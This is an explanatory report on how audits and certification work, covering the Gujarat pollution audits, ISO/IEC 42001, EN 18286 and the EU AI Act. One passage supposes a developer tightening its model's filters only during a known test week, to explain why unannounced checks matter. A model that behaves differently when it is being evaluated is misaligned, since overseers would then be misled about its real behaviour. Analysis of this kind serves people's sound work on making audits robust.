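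Suppose an average factory has 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, and the factories that decide to get certified have 4. A few years later, the certified factories are down to 3. Similar factories that started at 4 but never got certified are at 3.75. The original gap between 5 and 4 reflects which factories chose to get certified. The certified factories improved by 25%, but part of that would have happened anyway. The best estimate of certification's effect is the gap between 3.75 and 3, or 20% fewer injuries.

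David Levine and Michael Toffel used this kind of comparison for ISO 9001 in a 2010 study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. They matched each company that adopted the standard with a similar one that didn't. Adopters were more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. ISO 9001 isn't a workplace-safety standard, so the weak result on injuries isn't surprising.

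OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for managing workplace safety. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel combined certifiers' client records with US government injury data. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, and that after certification they had about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces. This is among the best evidence that a certified management system can reduce harm, but it doesn't come from an experiment. A determined new safety manager might both seek certification and reduce injuries by other means, and matching workplaces on past records can't fully rule that out.

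These results are compatible with those from Gujarat. A company can improve because it prepares for an audit, even if the auditor wouldn't have caught a lie. Employers also bear some of the cost of injuries, through lost work and insurance, so many want the safety system to work. The pollution from Gujarat's factories harmed their neighbours instead, and the factories had good reason to want a false report. AI developers are probably somewhere in between. A developer loses customers if its chatbot gives bad answers, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the chatbot's help may never have been customers.

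### Which features mattered

Who chooses the auditor seems to matter a great deal. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same factory didn't stop false reports, since a firm that lost one client could use its reputation for leniency to find another. The effect of payment alone is harder to judge. The OHSAS 18001 results suggest that a certificate can still have value when the client pays for it, while the PIP case shows that a long commercial relationship can accompany more lenient findings.

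Unannounced checks are valuable because companies can prepare for an announced audit. PIP needed to hide its drums of industrial gel only when auditors were due. An AI developer that knew the date of a test could tighten its model's filters for that week.

Independent measurement did the most to reveal the truth. Engineering colleges exposed the false readings in Gujarat, and SiteAdvisor's machines found junk mail and spyware coming from sites with TRUSTe's seals. For AI, a second team could rerun a random sample of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model. If both teams used the same method, this would work well for measurements such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, but much less well for an auditor's opinion of a company's safety culture, which isn't a test result that a second team can reproduce.

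Sanctions have to reach both the company and the auditor. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution because they could lose their electricity if an auditor reported truthfully. TRUSTe paid $200,000 eight years after it first missed recertifications. Thirteen years after the fraud was discovered, the French courts were still deciding what TÜV Rheinland owed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several of these remedies for audits of companies that build the most capable models. It recommends standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. It also calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Some new AI laws contain independence rules too.

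Disclosure is the cheapest of these remedies and probably the weakest. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable, yet the false reports continued. Random assignment would be more promising, but an AI auditor may need months to learn how a developer works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year.

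## ISO/IEC 42001: the certifiable management system for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for an AI management system, and companies can get certified against it. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, from a frontier developer to a bank that buys a chatbot. The audits follow the same three-year cycle as those for ISO/IEC 27001. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025.

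### What the standard adds

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text unchanged. It shares much with ISO/IEC 27001, including the seven clauses of requirements, the internal audits and the statement of applicability. The main difference is that an AI risk assessment must cover the consequences for the organisation, for individuals and for societies, whereas a security risk assessment covers what could happen to an organisation's information.

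The company must also carry out an AI system impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may affect people. It must cover the system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse", and take account of the technical and social setting. The company uses the results in its risk assessment. It repeats both assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

For example, a company might make a chatbot that answers questions about medicines for a pharmacy chain. In its impact assessment, the company might record that some customers will misread a dose, that parents will ask about children although the chatbot's data cover only adults, and that someone may ask how much of a drug would kill them. In the risk assessment, the company then rates the likelihood and consequences of each and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk.

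ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies more freedom in assessing risk than the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, which fixes three kinds of loss to look for. The company sets its own "AI objectives" and identifies risks that could help or hinder them. An annex suggests eleven objectives, such as fairness, safety and robustness, and seven sources of risk, but the company decides which are relevant. The impact assessment limits this freedom, because a company that left safety out of its objectives would still have to study the effects on people.

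Another annex lists 38 controls under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. Of these controls, 25 require the company to document something. None of the 38 sets a numerical limit. As under ISO/IEC 27001, a company can add its own controls, and it can leave some out if it gives a reason. ISO/IEC 42001 also gives detailed guidance on each control, but a company doesn't have to explain which parts it ignores.

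### One developer, stage by stage

The pharmacy chatbot's developer would meet these controls throughout its pipeline. The third column gives examples of records an auditor might ask for.

| Stage | What the standard requires | Record to sample | What the developer decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data provenance | A documented process for recording where data came from | Source and change history of five training datasets | Whether to verify what data suppliers claim |
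| Design records | Documentation of the design and development | Reasons for choosing the model; security threats considered | The design itself |
| Verification and validation | Documented tests, with criteria for their use | Test plan, dated before the tests, and the results | The tests, their number and the permitted error rate |
| Release | A deployment plan, with "appropriate requirements" met first | Approvals for three releases, next to their test results | The release criteria and who signs |
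| Monitoring | A documented plan for operation; event logs while the system is in use | One month's alerts and the response to each | What to measure and when to raise an alarm |
| Reporting of concerns | A process for raising concerns about the company's role | Dates and outcomes of reports, without names | Deadlines and who investigates |

The most important entry in the last column is the permitted error rate. Suppose the company decides that the chatbot may give dangerous advice in at most one in 1,000 conversations. The standard requires the company to have criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, and managers must approve the remaining risk. But a limit of one in 100 could also conform. If the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a day, the first limit allows about 20 dangerous answers a day and the second about 200.

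The company also decides how many tests to run. The guidance recommends test data that represent the intended use but gives no sample size. By the rule of three, 3,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer would support the stricter limit with 95% confidence, while 300 would support only the looser one. If the company had set the stricter limit and run 300 tests, a good auditor would object that the evidence didn't meet the company's own criterion. An auditor who knew little statistics might accept the signed result because no test had failed.

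The standard doesn't automatically block the release if the chatbot fails its tests. According to the guidance, the company should reconsider or manage the shortcomings in the chatbot's intended use and performance requirements, and decide how to address the effects on people. It could retrain the model or restrict it to non-prescription medicines. It could also relax the limit, and if a manager approved the change and recorded a reason, an auditor might have no grounds for a finding. Under IEC 61508, by contrast, a supplier whose product misses the failure limit for a safety integrity level can't relax that limit.

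The guidance on reporting concerns is more specific. It recommends confidential or anonymous reports, protection from reprisals, and qualified staff with the power to investigate and to escalate problems to management. This matters because an engineer may know about a hazard that is missing from the risk assessment. Another control requires a way for outsiders, such as a patient's family, to report harm. An empty log of concerns could mean that nobody was worried or that nobody trusted the process, so the auditor would have to interview staff to find out.

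### Guidance for assessors and rules for certifiers

ISO has since published two companion standards. One of them, ISO/IEC 42005 (May 2025), gives guidance on impact assessments. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) describes how the standard helps organisations identify, evaluate and document effects on individuals, groups and society. The guidance covers benefits, harms, system failures and foreseeable misuse, and includes a taxonomy of harms. techUK's *Why consider AI system impact assessments* adds that the standard helps clear up confusion between risk and impact assessments. For the pharmacy chatbot, a wrong dose that injures a customer belongs in the impact assessment, while the resulting lawsuit is a risk to the company. The guidance could make assessments more thorough and easier to compare, but a company can conform to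 ISO/IEC 42001 without following it.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, according to ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025). BSI, the UK's national standards body, presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. That concern had some basis. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, recalls that one organisation claimed to have the first certificate before ISO had published the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Sigman works for Schellman, which certified Anthropic.

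The Indian accreditation body NABCB quotes many of the new rules in its checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, and the team as a whole must know all 38 controls and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. Certifiers need insurance or a similar arrangement in proportion to their clients' turnover. This seems sensible after the PIP litigation, but the rule excludes product liability.

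These rules address the conflict between consulting and certifying, but other conflicts can also make an auditor lenient. The client still picks the certifier, and Sigman advises companies to research and "strategically select" the right one. BSI sells training, pre-certification assessments and certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. The rules allow this if the courses are generic and open to the public, and if the assessments only establish the scope and whether the client is ready.

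Audit time is also limited. According to Sigman, the first stage of an audit typically takes one or two days and the second about one to three weeks, depending on scope. The yearly surveillance audits cover only a sample of the listed controls. ISO/IEC 42006 now includes an annex on audit time, and NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) directs certifiers to use that annex for companies that produce, provide or use AI, or combine these roles. Three weeks may be plenty of time to audit the pharmacy chatbot, but it's a short time for outsiders to learn how a frontier developer trains and tests its models.

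### Who is certified

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to have one. Schellman issued the certificate under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board, six months before ISO published its rules for AI certifiers. The Cloud Security Alliance has listed the certificate in its public registry since October 2025 (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025).

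The announcement gives the scope only as "our AI management system" and refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate. A customer who reads only the announcement can't tell whether the certified system covers the training of new models as well as the service customers use. Anthropic describes the certificate as independent validation of a comprehensive framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring". An auditor can confirm that the tests exist and follow Anthropic's procedures, but how rigorous they have to be depends largely on criteria Anthropic set.

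Other companies have certified named products. Amazon's first certificate, announced in November 2024, covered four cloud services, including Bedrock, through which customers can use models from several developers. Microsoft announced one for Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, and Salesforce has one for Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI. A certificate for named products is clearer to buyers, but it may leave out the work that matters most. Amazon's certificate for Bedrock doesn't cover how Anthropic trained the Claude models that customers use there. Amazon would only have to show that it has a process for checking that its suppliers fit its approach to responsible AI.

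The total number of certificates is unclear. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* mentions more than 100 organisations "working with BSI" to get one, but that figure includes companies still preparing and excludes other certifiers' clients. Certified firms range from large cloud providers to small businesses such as StackAware. Schellman (2024) described the preparations of StackAware, its client, in a blog post the two companies wrote together.

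As with Cyber Essentials, some of the demand comes from large customers. Sigman reports that Microsoft requires certification from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. Companies also seek certification because of new AI laws, although he cautions that a certificate doesn't guarantee compliance with any of them. European standards bodies have adopted the standard, as the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), shows. But a certified company gets no legal presumption that it complies with the EU's AI Act, because the standard covers how a company manages AI and the Act sets requirements for individual systems.

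### What conformity misses

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a company can manage risk in an orderly way and still release an unsafe model. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, points out that the standard governs an organisation's processes but leaves context, contracts or the law to define unacceptable risk. So two companies could hold the same certificate even if one's pharmacy chatbot gives dangerous advice ten times as often as the other's.

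*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) looks at this problem in robots, driverless cars and other AI systems that act in the physical world. It breaks the standard's clauses into 159 audit questions. For each question, it keeps the usual verdict on conformity and adds the part of the system concerned, how mature the company's practice is, how mature it should be given the risk, and what to do next.

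They applied the method to an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi stopped, but then pulled over, as programmed, while the pedestrian was still underneath. Its software had not adequately tracked the pedestrian's position, and remote staff couldn't intervene in time. Investigators also found shortcomings in how Cruise reported the accident.

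Public documents contained enough evidence to answer only 51 of the 159 questions, with 50 nonconformities and one conformity. Cruise is therefore not an example of a company that met the standard and failed anyway, and ISO hadn't yet published the standard when the accident happened. Accident reports also contain little about what a company did well, so the 50 nonconformities aren't a fair measure of Cruise as a whole.

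The case is more useful for comparing individual findings. Surve and colleagues recorded a major nonconformity for communication, because of how Cruise disclosed the accident, and another for operational control, because of how the car behaved after the collision. An ordinary audit report would give both the same grade under different clause numbers, although the first calls for better disclosure rules and the second for control software that keeps a car still after a collision. Other findings concerned the car's perception, which needed testing in more scenarios, and the remote staff, who needed enough time and authority to stop the car. An engineer would need to know which of these parts had failed, but the conformity verdict doesn't include this.

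Surve and colleagues found many problems when they answered the questions, but they had the accident reports in front of them, so their findings don't show that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would have prevented the accident. An auditor visiting a month earlier might well have found a documented pull-over procedure and a set of passed tests. To object, she would have had to imagine a pedestrian trapped under the car, which no clause would have prompted her to do.

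In the same paper, Surve and colleagues also tried to measure how far conformity and good practice can diverge, using an invented company called Meridian Robotics. Meridian met 143 of the 159 requirements (89.9%). They scored each practice from 0 to 4 on how well the company monitors it, improves it and coordinates it across the system, and counted an average of at least 2.5 as high assurance. Only 49 of the 143 conforming practices (34.3%) reached that level. Other reasonable scoring rules gave between 22.4% and 46.2%.

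These percentages are not evidence about real companies, because the researchers wrote Meridian's records, scored them and chose the threshold. One analyst wrote the questions, and nobody has tested whether different assessors would give the same answers. Still, the invented records contain some realistic pitfalls. Meridian has a well-tested emergency stop but doesn't monitor how its AI models perform in use. It also left its communication network, which carries the stop command, out of the management system's scope.

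### Can an open process catch what a list would miss?

Supporters of the standard can reply that its open wording is an advantage, because a company that keeps looking for new risks can respond to harms that the drafters of a fixed list would not have foreseen. To test this argument, suppose that six months after the pharmacy chatbot's release, some customers start talking to it at night about wanting to die. The developer had planned for questions about lethal doses, but not for people who want company in a crisis.

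Several parts of the standard could bring this to the company's attention. The event logs might show the conversations, a pharmacist might report a concern, or a relative might complain. Under the guidance, companies should also consider whether unanticipated uses are appropriate. The developer could then update its impact assessment and have the chatbot refer such customers to a crisis line within weeks. A committee would need much longer to add the hazard to a fixed list, as European bodies were still adopting the standard's 2023 text in 2026.

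The reply is right that an open process can work, but whether it does depends on choices the standard leaves to the company. The standard requires monitoring, for example, but the company decides what to monitor. If it measures only response times and customer ratings, it may never notice the conversations, because lonely customers might rate the chatbot highly. A company can also notice a hazard and dismiss it, as 23andMe did when its security team took a report of stolen data for a hoax.

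Rare and extreme harms are harder to manage under the standard. It never mentions biological weapons, for example, but a frontier developer could hardly leave them out of its impact assessment, since such misuse is plainly foreseeable and developers discuss it openly. An auditor could record the omission as a nonconformity. But learning from experience doesn't help much with these harms, because the first clear warning could be a catastrophe. The developer has to estimate the danger from tests before release and decide how much is acceptable, and the auditor has no outside limit to compare that decision with.

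Auditors could test the process more rigorously than they have to. They could ask which hazards the company has discovered since the last audit, how it found them, and what it changed. They could also work backwards from a known incident, a skill that ISO/IEC 42006 now requires of audit teams. If a developer had listed no new risks in a year for a chatbot with a million users, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the monitoring, although no clause makes an unchanged list a nonconformity.

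## EN 18286: quality management under the EU AI Act

EN 18286:2026 sets out a quality management system for companies that provide high-risk AI. A company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no such presumption. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write standards for the Act, adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It is the first standard for the Act to be cited there.

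### High-risk AI as a regulated product

Since 1985 the EU has kept its legal requirements for many products general and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. A manufacturer of lifts or toys must show that its product meets the law before selling it. The AI Act applies the same approach to high-risk AI. Its duties fall mainly on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name.

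Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. It can be a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as software in a medical device. Or its provider can intend it for a use on the Act's list, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Classification under the list depends mainly on the purpose the provider states, and the power of the underlying model doesn't affect it. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

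Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written quality management system with thirteen elements. These include a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for design and testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after release, incident reporting, record-keeping and a clear division of responsibility among managers and staff. A small company can have a simpler system than a large one, as long as the system gives the level of protection the Act requires. Article 17 mostly lists the elements without detailed requirements for each. For example, it requires tests before, during and after development but lets the provider decide how many.

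### What the standard covers

Suppose a company sells software that estimates from a caller's voice whether the caller is angry or distressed, so that a bank can pass the call to experienced staff. The AI Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, under biometrics. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 public draft of EN 18286 covers such a provider's work from the first legal check to the monitoring of the finished product.

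The company first identifies its legal requirements. One is the Act's ban on software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The company's software processes audio from the bank's employee as well as the caller, so the company must build it to analyse only the caller's side. The company records this in its compliance strategy, along with the standards it will follow and how it will show conformity. It also has to define which AI systems its quality management system covers.

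Next, the company divides the product's life into stages, from the first idea to retirement, and turns the legal requirements into a design. The design might let the software suggest a transfer but never end a call. Verification checks whether the software meets this design. The company might play it 500 recordings in which only the employee sounds angry and confirm that the software never produces a score. Validation checks whether the software works for its intended purpose, perhaps through a month-long trial at one branch.

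This product is hard to validate because nobody can observe what a caller feels. The company can only compare the software's scores with the opinions of people who listened to the same recordings. A reported accuracy of 90% would therefore mean 90% agreement with those listeners, and an auditor could confirm that figure without learning whether the callers were angry.

The data procedures should at least make the problem visible by documenting where the recordings came from, who labelled them and which accents are missing. The draft also covers the supply chain. If the company builds on another firm's speech model, it needs a contract that gives it enough information to test its own product and requires the supplier to tell it when the model changes.

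A change of that kind may require a fresh conformity assessment. The Act requires one when a provider makes a "substantial modification", a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining within limits that the provider set and assessed in advance doesn't count, which gives providers a reason to plan their updates.

After release, the company must keep collecting data on how the software performs and report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The company generally has 15 days to report after it learns of an incident, and less time for deaths and the gravest cases. A regulator should therefore hear about at least some failures that the company's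 own risk assessment missed, if the company recognises them and reports honestly.

The committee evidently rearranged part of the text after the public draft, because Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a presentation for the certifier BSI, cite some clause numbers that the draft doesn't contain. They describe the same main subjects as the draft, including requirements for each system, test gates, data, monitoring and incidents.

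### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not accepted

The European Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, which would have been simpler because companies already had this international standard. It decided that the standard was unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. For the voice company, losing the bank's contract would be a risk. Under the AI Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 narrows this difference by requiring an impact assessment, but a company can weigh the results against objectives it chose for itself.

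Naderi and colleagues explain that the two standards also differ in scope, with ISO/IEC 42001 covering how an organisation governs AI and EN 18286 covering whether a defined set of AI systems complies with the Act throughout their lives. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents. The clauses on leadership, staff and internal review overlap heavily, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of its existing system. BSI sells services for both standards and has an interest in presenting them as complementary, but this comparison fits the Commission's reasoning.

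"Quality" also has a different meaning in EN 18286. It means meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas in ISO's quality standards it means how well something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. The voice company's customer is the bank, but the rights at stake are those of the caller, who did not choose the software.

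This definition makes EN 18286 much less useful where the law sets few requirements. Naderi and colleagues judged that, for providers without high-risk systems, an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the standard's clauses, another 37% would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16% would lose their content. They warn that certified "quality" becomes nearly meaningless without a clear statement of what the company is measured against. A frontier developer could adopt the standard voluntarily, but the public would learn little from a certificate about risks that the rules for high-risk systems weren't written to cover, such as help with biological weapons.

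### What the presumption of conformity is worth

When the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, which means they are taken to meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. An authority inspecting the voice company would start by assuming that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, but could still look for evidence that the company hadn't followed the standard or that its system fell short. A competitor that ignored EN 18286 could also comply with the Act, but would have to justify its own method without the presumption.

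EN 18286 mainly addresses one article of the EU AI Act, on quality management, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it tells companies that the standard "changes everything". Following the standard creates no presumption that an AI system is accurate, that its training data are suitable or that staff can oversee it properly. Separate standards will cover risk management, data governance, logging, transparency and human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity.

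A company gets the presumption of conformity by following the standard, so it doesn't need to buy a certificate to get it. The presumption can later be limited or removed. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a cited standard doesn't fully meet the law, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Who assesses the system

For most uses on the Act's list, the provider assesses its own system. Article 43 of the Act sets the procedure for each type of system:

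| High-risk system | Who assesses conformity before release |
| --- | --- |
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or exam grading | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if those standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product |

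Naderi and colleagues wrongly state on one slide that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need a third-party assessment. Relying on this claim would be expensive for a company that sells hiring software.

Certain product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, products assessed this way can still count as high-risk, Mondaq reports, although some manufacturers had argued that they shouldn't.

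The voice company belongs in the biometrics rows, so its position depends on the progress of the standards. EN 18286 is not enough for it to assess itself, because that depends on the standards for the system's requirements, such as risk management and accuracy. Once its duties apply, the company would need a notified body until the Commission cites those standards. After that, it could follow them and assess itself. Good standards would therefore remove an outside check from one of the few listed uses that had one.

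A company that assesses itself verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to see whether the software meets the Act's requirements, and then checks that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. A manager signs a declaration of conformity, and the company puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. These steps do not require anyone outside the company to test the software or read the documentation.

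An overall error limit can hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose the software wrongly labels 5% of calm native speakers as angry, and 14% of calm callers with a foreign accent. The bank takes 10,000 calls a day, all from calm callers. The 8,000 native speakers produce 400 false alarms and the other 2,000 callers produce 280, so the overall rate is 6.8%. If the company had set itself a limit of 8%, the software would pass, although callers with an accent are almost three times as likely to be mislabelled.

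The Act's data rules require providers to look for biases like this one, and a careful engineer would break down the results by group. But the engineer who does the assessment may work for the manager who wants to launch the product. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported false readings, and here the company needs no auditor. If an authority later finds a breach, though, it can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). Authorities can also demand the company's documents and data. How much these powers deter companies will depend on how often authorities check.

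### Harm to fundamental rights

Even an honest assessor would struggle to decide whether the gap between 5% and 14% is acceptable. The draft standard for that decision, prEN 18228, was published for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The procedure resembles hazard analysis in functional safety, but it starts from the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and the provider must also judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable taken together. For the voice software, one foreseeable misuse is a bank manager switching the analysis to the employee's side of the call, which would be illegal.

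The provider has to set criteria for injuries and for risks to rights, such as VDE's examples of discrimination and intrusion into privacy. The borrowed procedure fits rights badly. A company can count injuries and compare the number with a limit, but whether callers with an accent suffer unlawful discrimination depends on what the software is for, how much worse their treatment is and whether the company had a fairer way to achieve the same aim. A small gap in treatment may be unlawful if the company could easily have closed it, while a larger one may be justified if it couldn't.

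Privacy is harder still, because a perfectly accurate system could be the most intrusive. Someone who calls to report a stolen card may not want the bank to know how frightened they are, and fewer errors wouldn't help them. An error limit therefore isn't enough to decide whether the product is acceptable.

Both standards offer guidance on the problem in their annexes. An annex in the draft of prEN 18228 covers variation in how the law protects fundamental rights and how to set criteria for acceptable interference. An annex in CEN-CENELEC's public draft of EN 18286 covers consulting interested parties about fundamental rights and estimating the effects on them. The drafts label both annexes "informative", meaning they contain guidance instead of requirements, so an auditor couldn't record a nonconformity just because a company had ignored them.

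That seems a pity, because consultation can turn up hazards the company hadn't imagined. Suppose the voice company meets a group for people who have had strokes. Its members point out that a stroke can flatten someone's voice, so the software might classify a desperate caller as calm and leave them in the ordinary queue. The company's test data included no such speakers. It could collect recordings of them and let any caller press a key to reach experienced staff. The European Commission explains that providers must already consider people under 18 and vulnerable groups when managing risks, and speaking to them is an obvious way to do so.

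An auditor could check whom the company consulted, what those people said and what the company changed as a result. This would be much better evidence than a signed statement that the company had "considered" fundamental rights. The company could still choose friendly groups or reject the advice it received, but if its reasons for rejecting advice were on file, an authority or a court could later judge them.

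### Late standards and new deadlines

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced the request with an amended one in 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. According to the Commission, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

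The original Act set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the duties on listed uses and 2 August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products. On 2 August 2026, EN 18286 had not yet been cited, and the public draft of the risk-management standard was less than three months old. In July 2026 legislators adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports.

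The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, gives the late standards as one reason complying had become harder than expected. It also cites delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The absence of the standards, which were meant to help companies follow the law, became an argument for postponing it.

The delay may last longer for some products. According to Mondaq, systems already in use before the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the voice company launched its software in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, it could keep selling the software without meeting those rules. This weakens the rules most for products that developers rarely update, since fast-changing AI systems will probably come under them sooner.

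The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself instead of waiting for the standards, and these also create a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also mentioned issuing guidance to fill the gaps, though guidance wouldn't create a presumption of conformity.

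### Private committees and public rights

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how CEN and CENELEC write these standards. EU courts have held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 they ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to the finished texts. The group argued that JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards, should be just as open. It wanted to know which organisations the committee's experts work for, which clients the consultants among them represent, and what happens in their meetings. It also argued that a few large technology companies dominate the work.

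The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until it appears in the Official Journal, so the court's reasoning doesn't extend to drafts or minutes. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and described standard-setting as a private, consensus-based activity that needs industry's technical knowledge. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers but don't vote or write the text.

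On industry dominance, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That is weak evidence against the complaint, because an independent expert could be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission holds no official statistics on this. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so outsiders can't check either side's claim.

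Civil society has some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for the quality-management and risk-management standards. The European trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that groups like these still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

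In a letter of April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and she asked for a meeting about the Commission's powers to require more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). On 25 November 2026 she closed the case without finding maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) concludes that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how to do so.

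The Commission's review may be meaningful but not strict. Under its checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 could hardly meet the second criterion literally, because a quality management system is largely about the company, and the public draft has clauses on both competence and resources. The risk-management draft may have trouble meeting the first, because it lets each provider set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

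That freedom also complicates the complaint about private committees. On the hardest questions of rights, JTC 21 has so far written a procedure and left the answer to the provider. If it published every agenda and every expert's employer, the public would know who had shaped the procedure. But callers to the bank still wouldn't know how many mistakes the voice company had decided to accept for people with their accent. That figure would be in the company's own risk-management file.

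## The EU code of practice for the most capable AI models

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on a product's intended use, so they don't suit a general-purpose model that people can use for almost anything. For the most capable of these models, the Act instead requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this in the ten commitments of its Safety and Security chapter. The chapter requires every such developer to assess four listed risks and search for others.

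### Which models and companies

Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Their statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

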